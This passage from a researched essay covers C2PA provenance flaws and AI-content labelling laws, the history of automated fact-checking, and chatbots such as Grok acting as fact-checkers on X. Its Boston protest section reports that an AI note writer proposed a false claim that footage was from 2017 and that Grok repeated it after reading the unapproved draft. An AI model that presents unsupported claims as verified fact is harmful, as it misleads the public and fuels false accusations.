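Adoption by toolmakers looks healthier. C2PA reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by mid-May 2026, less than a year after the launch, and that more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. Leica, Sony, Canon and Google sell cameras or phones that can sign pictures. Apple had not committed to the standard when Katz wrote in August, which matters a great deal because people take so many photographs with iPhones.

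### Flaws in the C2PA specifications

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues, including researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the NSA, published what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They built a formal model of the protocols to search systematically for attacks, and they tested the software that reads credentials. They concluded that the specifications achieve neither of their two stated security goals, nor any of three others that the researchers consider essential: agreement on the time of signing, agreement between different checking tools, and protection of every part of the file.

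The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. When a signing key is compromised, its owner can revoke the associated certificate, but C2PA does not require verification tools to check for revocation. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the image's signature as valid. A competing tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

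Timestamps were another weak point. An outside service can certify when a file was signed, but nothing in the signed data refers to that certificate, so an attacker can replace it with another. The researchers changed the date on an image this way, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. With a picture of a protest or a battle, the date may be what people dispute.

Some weaknesses come from an attempt to protect privacy. The specifications allow software to leave certain data, such as a photographer's location, outside the signature's protection so that someone can delete it later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro did this with GPS coordinates. The researchers inserted a false location, and a conforming tool displayed it without detecting the change. They propose additional signatures that would allow deletion but not forgery. C2PA had also made revocation checks optional to protect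 privacy, and the researchers argue that a different way of checking would protect it better.

Credentials can also fail without an attacker. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

In security research, a system fails to meet a goal if one practical attack defeats it. The analysis therefore shows that a determined forger could produce misleading credentials, but not that most existing credentials mislead anyone. The cryptography held up, and the faults lie in how the specifications use it. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA "a promising idea" but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice is sound because these are uses where someone has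 a motive to forge a record.

C2PA has addressed some of the criticism. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, version 2.3 of the specifications, released in January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporated some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Young and colleagues add that, since version 2.3, the conformance programme assigns security levels to signing certificates, so platforms can tell well-protected signers from poorly protected ones.

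C2PA's July guidance does not mention the analysis and describes the conformance programme as giving buyers an "independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly and meets a minimum level of security. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version of the programme and found that it relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine how a product worked or inspect its code. The programme may have become stricter since then. But Adobe's and Verifieddit's tools both conformed and still gave conflicting verdicts on the Nikon image, so a buyer could not have relied on the signal in that case.

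The guidance concedes that "no single technique is sufficient on its own", since people can strip metadata and defeat watermarks, and fingerprints give only probable matches. It recommends using all three techniques together.

### Combining the methods, and turning them round

Young and colleagues examined how much it would help to combine signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. They assumed that a company creates an image in a secure data centre, signs it, adds a watermark, and stores a fingerprint and a copy of the manifest. They then listed the combinations of results that a checking tool might get from the three methods after various edits and attacks, and found 60. In 20 of these, the tool could confirm with high confidence that the file was the one originally signed and that its record had not changed.

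All 20 high-confidence outcomes fall into two situations: either the manifest is still attached and matches the image, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches. The fingerprint never provides high confidence, and a watermark cannot do so without a matching manifest. The figure of 20 out of 60 counts types of outcome and does not measure how often each would occur. According to the paper, most files will probably fall outside the system until C2PA is more widespread.

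A layered system can therefore recover a manifest that a platform has stripped. But the recovered manifest must match the image exactly. If the platform has also compressed the image, the watermark may still be readable, but the hash no longer matches and the tool can report only a low-confidence result. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results by default and leave weaker evidence to forensic specialists. They also suggest that platforms consider adding a new manifest whenever they alter an upload.

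Showing weak results gets more images labelled but also gives attackers an opportunity. One of the "reversal" attacks that Young and colleagues describe doesn't require forging a mark. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit, and the tool correctly signs the file as modified with AI. If a platform then reduces that record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the entire photograph as fake, even though all the software worked as designed.

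The proposed defence is to show a thumbnail of the original and highlight the edited area, so that viewers can see how little changed. This seems sensible, but it requires more of viewers than a label does, and Young and colleagues leave detailed studies of how people use such displays to later work. The attack also shows why counting labels can't show whether labelling helps, since an audit like Indicator's could count the doctored photograph as a success.

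The opposite deception is also possible. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) considers files in which a valid manifest contradicts the watermark. A tool that checks only the signature could accept such a file even if its watermark would identify the picture as AI-made.

### What the law now requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*), so the duty now covers both old and new systems. Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

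EU law requires more AI content to be marked than to be disclosed to viewers. Organisations that use AI systems must label deepfakes and disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, with some exceptions. A company can therefore mark an image as the law requires without viewers knowing that AI made it, which is Ball's main complaint. A voluntary code of practice goes further, and Indicator counts 82 signatories who have agreed to build a public detector.

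California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. The state then rewrote it through SB 1000, in force since 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out the changes. The act originally covered systems with more than a million monthly users, but now applies to any generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure in this media and offer a free tool that reads it, but they no longer have to offer users a visible label.

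Some of California's most important requirements have not yet taken effect. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data, preserve it and show it to users. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer signed records. Indicator's audits found that provenance data was being lost at upload and display. The platform rule addresses this, so 2027 will give the first real evidence of whether legal requirements work better than voluntary pledges.

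The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues had already criticised this wording in the original act as an aspiration that current technology cannot meet, but SB 1000 kept it. Yet the bill's own findings described provenance technology as "still developing", according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Much will depend on how courts and regulators read the feasibility clause, because a strict reading would require marks that nobody can build, while a lenient one might allow marks that cropping removes.

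Preserving records also carries risks for people who have nothing to hide about their use of AI. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, relays a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary maker films corporate wrongdoing and wants to send the footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name when she installed it. C2PA makes most such details optional and removable, but Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, warn that companies' products may override those protections. SB 1000 generally bars verification tools from revealing personal information without consent, but anyone with the file can still inspect the metadata with other software.

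Checking text for a watermark still lags well behind adding one. On the day the European grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors. Opening the detectors to everyone would help teachers and editors, but it would also help forgers test their alterations. California's SB 1000 addresses the same problem for images and sound by letting providers impose reasonable limits on access to their detection tools to prevent malicious use.

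## Automated fact-checking before chatbots

A correctly signed and labelled video can still show a politician saying something false. Automated fact-checking checks the statement itself, wherever the recording came from. Fact-checkers had good reason to want help. In 2017 Hassan, Arslan and colleagues estimated in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* that researching and writing up a typical claim took about a day. They cited research in which phrases typically spread from the news media to blogs in two and a half hours.

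### One claim, step by step

Researchers usually divide the work into four steps:

- Spotting: software scans speeches, broadcasts or posts for sentences that contain a claim worth checking.
- Matching: it compares each claim with a database of published fact-checks, since politicians often repeat themselves.
- Retrieval: if nobody has checked the claim before, it searches trusted sources for evidence.
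- Verdict: it compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted or undecided. Some systems also write an explanation.

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) discusses a false claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022. Software might miss this claim at the first step. The claim contains a number, often a sign of a checkable fact, but it is worded as a prediction, and the spotting software supplied by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, discards predictions because nobody can verify them. If the claim got through, the matching step would find nothing until a fact-checker had published an article about it.

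A search for evidence might then turn up the tax legislation that the claim distorted. The legislation neither supports nor specifically contradicts the claim, so a program that compares the two texts has no basis for calling the claim false. A human fact-checker asks how the speaker knows, traces the claim to the legislation and explains that the speaker has misread it. The legislation counts against the claim only because the speaker relied on it. Glockner and colleagues call this link the "source guarantee". They argue that a program working only from the claim's wording faces a circular problem, because it would have to know that the claim was false before it could recognise the legislation as the source.

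Claims with precise figures can be just as hard to check. Glockner and colleagues examined a claim that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco were illiterate. There were no comparable statistics to check it against. The fact-checkers rejected the claim because it rested on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency.

### ClaimBuster and Squash

Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington started building ClaimBuster in December 2014. In a paper on the system, Hassan and colleagues acknowledged that no existing system truly automated fact-checking, and wrote that theirs, once complete, was "positioned to become the first-ever end-to-end fact-checking system". A demonstration paper from the same year was titled *ClaimBuster: The First-ever Automated, Live Fact-checking System*, without that qualification, but the detailed evaluation covered only how well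 the system spotted claims to check.

For that step, the team paid volunteers to label more than 20,000 sentences from American presidential debates between 1960 and 2012 as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or worth checking. They trained a classifier on 8,231 of them. When it labeled a sentence worth checking, it was right 72% of the time, and it found 67% of the sentences that the volunteers had put in that class. It did better when it only had to rank sentences, with about 94% of its top 100 worth checking.

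On Twitter, the equivalent figure was 19%. The base-rate effect explains part of this fall. Nearly a quarter of the debate sentences were worth checking, but only 39 of the 1,000 political tweets in the test were, so even a perfect ranking could not have scored above 39%. The classifier placed only about half of those 39 in its top 100, which suggests that the shift from debates to tweets also hurt it. It was still useful, since someone who read the top 200 tweets would have found 29 of the 39.

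Hassan and colleagues also compared ClaimBuster's scores with the choices of professional fact-checkers in 21 primary debates before the 2016 election. Sentences that CNN checked averaged 0.433, against 0.258 for the rest, and the result for the fact-checking site PolitiFact was almost identical. Despite this difference, an editor who read only sentences scoring above 0.5 would probably have missed many of the claims journalists chose.

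Spotting helped in practice. Adair, Stencel and colleagues report in *The human touch in automated fact-checking* that algorithms saved journalists considerable time during the 2018 midterm elections by sifting online content. They had helped build the tools they were assessing, but the claim is modest and plausible.

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, wanted to show fact-checks on screen during live speeches. His team at Duke University built Squash, which turned speech into text, used ClaimBuster to pick out claims and looked for matches in a database of published fact-checks. The database relied on ClaimReview, a system of tags that fact-checkers add to their web pages so that software can identify the claim, the speaker and the verdict. *Squash report card* (Adair, 2020) reports that Squash displayed six relevant fact-checks during the 2019 State of the Union address and 14 a year later.

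Adair (2021) documented the failures of his team's own platform in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*. Google's speech recognition turned a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa" into "armpit sweat". The matching software paired a remark by President Trump about men walking on the moon with an article about road permits, because both contained the word "years". The team added a tool that let a human editor choose the right match or reject them all.

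The most frustrating problem was that Squash often had nothing to show, which even perfect matching would not have fixed. It found two matches in more than an hour during a news conference by President Biden. Adair's colleagues estimated that it needed dozens of published fact-checks on a candidate, across many topics. It did best at national debates and party conventions, and the team could not use it for state and local events.

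Viewers also could not tell which statement the word "False" referred to, because each fact-check stayed on screen for 15 seconds, long enough for the candidates to make two more claims.

### FEVER and the missing evidence

Squash depended on old fact-checks. To judge new claims, a system has to find evidence and reason from it, and researchers needed many examples to train and test such systems. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) supplied 185,445 examples. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims based on them, and altered many by negating them or swapping one name for another. Annotators who had not seen the original sentence then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

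FEVER's scoring was stricter than that of many earlier tests. A system earned credit for correctly labeling a claim "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returned the right sentences as evidence. The best system that Thorne and colleagues built scored 31.87%, or 50.91% when they ignored the evidence. Guessing would have scored about 33% without the evidence requirement. They claimed only that FEVER was a challenging test that would encourage progress.

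FEVER falls short as a model of journalism because its annotators made false claims by altering true sentences, so the facts needed to refute them were usually already available. For example, Wikipedia contains the fact that refutes "Telemundo is an English-language television network." But real misinformation often spreads because nobody has yet published reliable information on the subject.

Glockner and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and another fact-checking site, Snopes, and read each article to see how the journalists had refuted the claim. They set aside 25 that involved matters such as doctored images or scam websites. The other 75 divided as follows:

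| Main way the journalists refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the speaker's own source or reasoning did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim directly | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on expert statements | 1 |

FEVER-style systems look for evidence that directly contradicts a claim, but the journalists had used such evidence in only about 27% of cases (20 claims). Many of those claims still required difficult reasoning. To refute the claim that nobody had thought about illegal immigration until Trump raised it, a checker would have to find the date of his campaign announcement and compare how often people mentioned the subject before and after.

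The sample is small, and both sites choose which claims to check and work mostly on English-speaking countries, so the share could be quite different elsewhere. Some articles also combined several methods, and Glockner and colleagues had to decide which was the main one. But the figure would have to be very far off for contradictory evidence to be normally available.

Several research groups tried to make their tests more realistic by collecting claims from fact-checking sites. Glockner and colleagues reviewed ten datasets of real misinformation and found that none supplied evidence that was both sufficient for a verdict and available before fact-checkers published their own. In MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence gathered through Google searches, at least 70% of false claims appeared to come with leaked evidence, such as a snippet from another site's fact-check calling the story a hoax.

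They then trained a language model called BERT on this material. It predicted the correct truthfulness rating for about 59% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, but only about 26% of those without. When the researchers removed the claim and supplied only the search snippets, the model did just as well on the leaked examples, so it could hardly have been checking the claim against the snippets. The gap was smaller for Snopes, where most of the claims were false and a model could score well by rating claims false.

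Using earlier fact-checks is sensible when a politician repeats an old claim. But this is the same as the matching step, and a high score on it is very weak evidence that a system can check new claims.

### What researchers meant their systems to do

Schlichtkrull and colleagues' study of 100 papers helps explain why the field kept working on tests like these. They chose the most cited papers from a public list that accompanies a survey of the field. Two of them marked passages that described who would use a system, how and for what purpose. They developed their labels during a first reading, then relabelled every paper with a fixed list in a second. Their agreement on the intended uses was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

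While 56% of the papers were vague about use, 22% proposed automating fact-checking completely and 18% proposed assisting professional or citizen journalists. (A paper could fall into more than one group.) Among the papers that proposed replacing fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, meaning that a model assigned a label or score to a claim. Only 31% included a step to retrieve evidence, although finding and explaining evidence is fact-checkers' main work.

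There was little demand for the labels either. According to Schlichtkrull and colleagues, *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) found that professionals strongly doubted that such scores were useful. Where papers did describe a clear use, only 18% of those descriptions cited any research to show that it could work.

The study drew mainly on introductions, so it may have missed uses that papers discussed in later sections, and its list of highly cited papers favours older work. Its criticism comes partly from an insider. Andreas Vlachos, who co-wrote the study, helped to create FEVER, and the study lists the FEVER paper among its examples of vagueness. Schlichtkrull and colleagues guess that competing for the top score on a shared test is easier than involving fact-checkers in the evaluation.

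### Full Fact's promise and its product

The charity Full Fact employed fact-checkers and still promised too much. In August 2016, Babakar and Moy wrote in *The State of Automated Factchecking* that practical automated fact-checking was "months, not years, away". They said that, with appropriate funding, Full Fact could deliver the first fully automated system, from monitoring to publication, within 12 months. One of the system's four parts, Robocheck, would add verdicts to live television without human intervention.

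The planned system would respond to claims that Full Fact had already checked, and would check new ones only if they concerned certain statistics for which Full Fact had well-organised data. Babakar and Moy said that a machine able to replace everything human fact-checkers do was "a very long way off". They preferred a tool that could check 10% of claims accurately to one that checked 20% and got half of them wrong, since the second would create work.

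These qualifications were less prominent that November, when Google gave Full Fact €50,000. Full Fact announced "the first fully automated end-to-end factchecking system" and recalled its August claim that, with the right funding, every willing journalist could have a tool within 12 months. The charity did tell a reporter that some claims would always need human judgment, according to Engadget's *Full Fact wants to automate fact checking to fight fake news* (2016).

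More funding followed in June 2017, when, according to *Full Fact is developing two new tools for automated fact-checking*, two foundations gave $500,000 for Live and Trends, which Full Fact planned to launch in 2018. In May 2019 Google's charitable arm awarded $2 million over three years to Full Fact and three partners, including the fact-checkers Africa Check and Chequeado. Full Fact (2019) said the four organisations would use AI to "dramatically improve and scale" fact-checking, and no longer mentioned the fully automated system.

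The resulting product does the first two steps of the pipeline. Full Fact says more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use its tools daily, in three languages. On a typical weekday the software processes about a third of a million sentences from news sites, broadcasts, podcasts and social media. It labels claims by type, filters them by topic and finds repeats of claims Full Fact has checked before, while journalists do the checking. In one case the tools found several members of parliament repeating a misleading claim about migrant numbers, which let Full Fact ask them to correct the record.

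These are the charity's own figures, and they measure adoption rather than changes in public belief. Even so, few systems in this field have so many regular users. In Arabic-speaking countries, fact-checkers have published more than 200 articles about claims they found with the tools. The forecast of automatic verdicts within a year was an overpromise, even allowing for its condition about funding, and Full Fact now says that human experts "aren't going anywhere anytime soon". But the charity did build something valuable from the more modest half of its plan.

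### When the customers left

Full Fact's next setback was the loss of its Google funding, all of which had ended by October 2025. In 2024 Google had provided more than £1 million of the charity's £2.9 million income, directly or through funds that Google supports, including £443,482 for the AI tools. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* that the charity cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. It owns the tools and continues to develop them.

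Full Fact (2025), a charity that had just lost a third of its income, believes that Google and other American technology companies were influenced by a perceived need to please the Trump administration. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Google had already made another decision that affected fact-checkers everywhere when, in June 2025, it stopped using ClaimReview tags to show the claim and the verdict in its search results. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) reports that fact-checkers had tagged more than 200,000 articles since 2015. In 2019, Google said that tagged articles appeared in its search and news results roughly 4 billion times a year. Few other fixes had reached so many screens, though an appearance on a results page does not mean that anyone read the verdict.

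In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its programme of paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had become "too politically biased", and the company turned to notes written by users instead. Full Fact expected the programme to end worldwide eventually, but as of June 2026 Meta was still running it in other countries and still paying Full Fact, which had received £353,475 from the company in 2024.

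Logically, a company in West Yorkshire, was more exposed. Lyric Jain founded it in 2017 to combine AI with human fact-checkers, and it raised almost £30 million. In 2021 it announced UK partnerships with TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. TikTok and Meta later ended their contracts for "commercial reasons", a phrase UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* quotes from The Times. In July 2025 Logically entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, and immediately sold its technology and brand to a company run by one of its early investors. The sale saved more than 50 full-time jobs.

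The lost contracts may be only part of the explanation. BusinessCloud quotes a source who told the Times of India that checking facts for platforms "was not an attractive business" and that Logically had been winding it down in favour of governments and corporate clients. By then, Logically was promising on its website to detect risks before they became crises. This account doesn't include any measure of how accurate its software was. Poor results, the cost of the service or a change in political climate could each have contributed to the platforms' decisions.

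In other cases, the order of events separates the technical shortfall more clearly from the loss of customers. Squash ran out of matching fact-checks in 2021, while Facebook was one of its funders, and Glockner and colleagues published their findings in 2022. Google and Meta did not withdraw money until 2025, so their withdrawals cannot explain why software could not judge new claims in 2021. Nor do the withdrawals show that the more modest tools had failed. Zuckerberg complained about the fact-checkers' politics, and Full Fact's tools still did the same job after Google's funding stopped.

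The two problems make each other worse, because matching works only if people keep publishing fact-checks. Full Fact's head of public affairs told Tobitt that the charity was probably producing fewer of them than a year earlier, which leaves its software with fewer new verdicts to match.

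## Chatbots as fact-checkers on X

Squash could show a verdict only if a journalist had already published one. A chatbot built on a large language model can search the web for evidence about a claim that nobody has checked and write its own verdict. Chatbots should therefore be a good test of whether better technology alone can make fact-checking software work as promised.

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best evidence on AI fact-checking because people use it there in public. Users tag a chatbot under a post to ask whether the post is true. Developers also run AI programs that write Community Notes, the short corrections that X displays beneath a post once volunteers who usually disagree with each other have found them helpful.

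### Tagging a chatbot under a post

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to users on X in March 2025. A user who doubts a post can reply with a question such as "@grok is this true?", and Grok answers publicly beneath it. The AI search company Perplexity runs an account that works the same way.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied these requests. Their figures have changed between versions of the paper. The newest, version 5 of September 2026, is titled *Fact-checking using AI*. It counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two chatbots between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report its main results.

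Three professional fact-checkers hired for the study also rated 188 of the posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). With so few posts, either figure could easily be off by several points.

The earlier version was less favourable. On 100 posts, Grok's replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's models did better when the researchers queried them directly than when the public bot answered on X, so a model's score may overstate the quality of the replies that users saw.

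Agreement rates also treat all disagreements alike, whether a chatbot gets a date wrong or two fact-checkers differ over whether a slanted post is misleading. A fact-check needs evidence as well as a verdict. Wack and Warren examined Grok's answers from early 2026 and found that only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, which a reader cannot check, and the rest gave no evidence.

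People do seem to learn from the answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, described in the earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?*, chatbot fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that an answer came from Grok, their response depended on their party, which did not happen with Perplexity. An older experiment, less relevant to today's chatbots, was more discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot identified 90% of false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The fact-checks also did harm in some cases, such as when the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false and readers became less likely to believe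 it.

Few people on X see Grok's answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on the platform. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. Grok usually answered within three minutes, but users who wanted something verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared, by which time many others had presumably read it and moved on.

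### How much depends on existing fact-checks

A chatbot with web access may find that a journalist has already checked the claim, in which case it is only matching the claim to an existing fact-check, as older tools did.

A Stanford-led test shows how much difference a published fact-check can make. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings for more than 6,000 claims, on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines precision, the share of the model's predictions of that rating that were correct, with recall, the share of claims PolitiFact gave that rating that the model identified. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would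 give about 0.16.

Without web access or other help, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions designed to reason at length gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited anything. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a searchable database raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

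Each summary in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the experiment cannot support their conclusion that the models' main limitation is access to the right information and not how they reason about it. The database covered the tested claims, and a search for the six most relevant summaries included the matching one 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes the summaries as high-quality evidence without mentioning that they contained the answer. Web search raises the same problem, since GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

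The test does show that these models could reliably use a fact-check once they had it, which Squash often could not do. It is weaker evidence about current chatbots, because the models dated from 2024 and early 2025. In August 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots debunked most of the Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tried on them, and passed the falsehoods on less often than search engines did.

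Full Fact also tested several chatbots that summer, asking them about false claims before and after it published articles on those claims. Grok and one of Google's Gemini models used an article to correct their answers about AI-made pictures of Earth, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong answers.

### How Community Notes scores a note

A chatbot's reply appears whether or not anyone agrees with it. A Community Note has to earn its place through a scoring system, which Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, describe. In outline, it works like this:

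1. Volunteers rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. Software uses their rating histories to place them on a scale, with people who tend to disagree far apart. The scale turns out to match political left and right closely.
3. For each note, the software separates the support that raters' positions explain from the support that they don't. The second part determines the note's helpfulness score.
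4. X displays the note if the score passes a threshold and the note says that the post is potentially misleading.

The software does this by fitting an equation to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's position × note's position).

Suppose 150 people on the left and 50 on the right rate a note, and 90% of the left but only 10% of the right find it helpful. A second note gets 65% from each side. The first note would win a simple vote, 70% to 65%. If the left sits at −1 on the scale and the right at +1, and both sides are equally generous, the equation gives the first note 50% support with a strong tilt to the left. The second has 65% support and no tilt, so it gets the higher score.

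The software also applies a fixed penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero. Only a large number of ratings can outweigh it, so a good note that few people have rated may stay hidden.

This caution slows notes down and limits how many appear. On the posts Bobek and colleagues studied, the median time from the post to the first note was 10 hours, and to the first note that raters found helpful, 21 hours. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found in November 2025 that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September still had no settled rating. Notes that do appear seem to help, since posts with a visible note attract fewer likes and reposts, according to research CJR cites.

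### AI programs that write notes

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. By January 2026, they accounted for about 18% of the notes that raters had approved, according to Indicator. In May, Indicator reported that eight bots were writing half of X's notes (cited in Li and Bakker).

Li and Bakker built and ran one of these writers from November 2025 to January 2026. Their program received posts that users had flagged, used a version of Grok to search for evidence, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was warranted and, if so, to write it. It skipped more than a third of the posts it retrieved, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading. It published 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

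| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| Reached display | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Individual raters preferred the AI notes. Raters near the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 out of 1 and AI notes about 0.10 more. The advantage was similar on the left but only about 0.01 on the right. The advantage was also modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. In 71% of these comparisons the two notes got equal ratings, and raters preferred the AI note in 54.4% of the rest.

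Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and less biased language. But among those who had criticisms, about as many called the AI notes incorrect as the human ones. They were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the program had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

AI notes received better ratings but were not displayed more often, probably in part because of X's own rules. X let AI writers respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while human volunteers could respond at once. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. Later notes received fewer ratings, and the scoring system penalised them for it.

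When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher than the human ones. 2.4% of AI notes passed the display threshold, compared with 1.9% of human notes, but that difference could be due to chance. It is uncertain whether AI notes would be displayed more often than human ones if both could start at the same time.

### The Boston protest video

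The most instructive error involved both systems. On 18 October 2025, MSNBC broadcast aerial footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston. An AI note writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a Community Note saying the video was from 2017. A screenshot in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) shows that X marked the draft "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". Raters never approved it.

The false claim spread anyway. BBC Verify, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), reported that Grok repeated it several times, apparently after reading the draft note. The draft gave three links about protests in 2017, but none supported its claim about the footage. Supporters of President Trump shared screenshots of the draft and of Grok's replies, and Senator Ted Cruz accused Democrats of "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017".

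PolitiFact used a television monitoring service to confirm that MSNBC had aired the footage on the day of the protest, and found similar footage from four Boston-area stations. Cruz's post later disappeared, and the AI writer's account acknowledged the mistake.

The scoring system worked as intended, as it did when raters blocked another AI note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Trump's presidency. But this safeguard controlled only whether X officially displayed the note. It did not stop Grok from treating an unapproved draft as a source, and a screenshot of a draft looks much like a screenshot of an approved correction. An agreement rate like the one for Grok-3 would count each of these replies as a single disagreement, no matter how many people then accused a broadcaster of fraud.

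### Posts that people doubted

Wack and Warren measured how often Grok and Community Notes covered the same posts. They took a 10% random sample of requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true", and kept 29,294 posts that were still online and were not replies. Someone had doubted, or pretended to doubt, each of these posts. Yet only 15.6% had received any Community Note by the following October, and only 3.3% had one on display. When a note appeared, it typically arrived more than seven hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered in about a minute.

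Many of these posts may not have needed correcting. Grok gave a clear verdict of true or false on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those to be true. Grok's verdicts could be wrong. Perplexity agreed with about four in five of them in a smaller sample, but two language models can make the same mistakes. Even among the posts that Grok judged false, only 7.0% had a displayed note.

When a post is true but widely doubted, the helpful response is to confirm it. Volunteers can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, and they had written 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample. X could not display any of these notes. Wack and Warren found the restriction in the published scoring code, whose approval rules skip such notes before considering their ratings. Yet raters had marked them helpful more often than notes that criticised posts (60.6% versus 50.0%).

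X's explanation is that raters in 2022 often said accurate posts did not need a note. That would be a good reason not to confirm every accurate post, but Wack and Warren found that in that year's ratings, people who rejected a note gave this reason far more often for critical notes (49.4%) than for confirming ones (11.2%). X says it plans to make confirming notes eligible for display.

Professional fact-checkers' verdicts are similarly skewed towards falsehoods, and only 8% of those in a collection from 39 organisations were "true". The cause is different, because fact-checkers choose which claims to investigate, whereas a chatbot answers whatever people ask. A chatbot can therefore confirm a real event to someone who wrongly doubts it.

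### The old promise and the new limits

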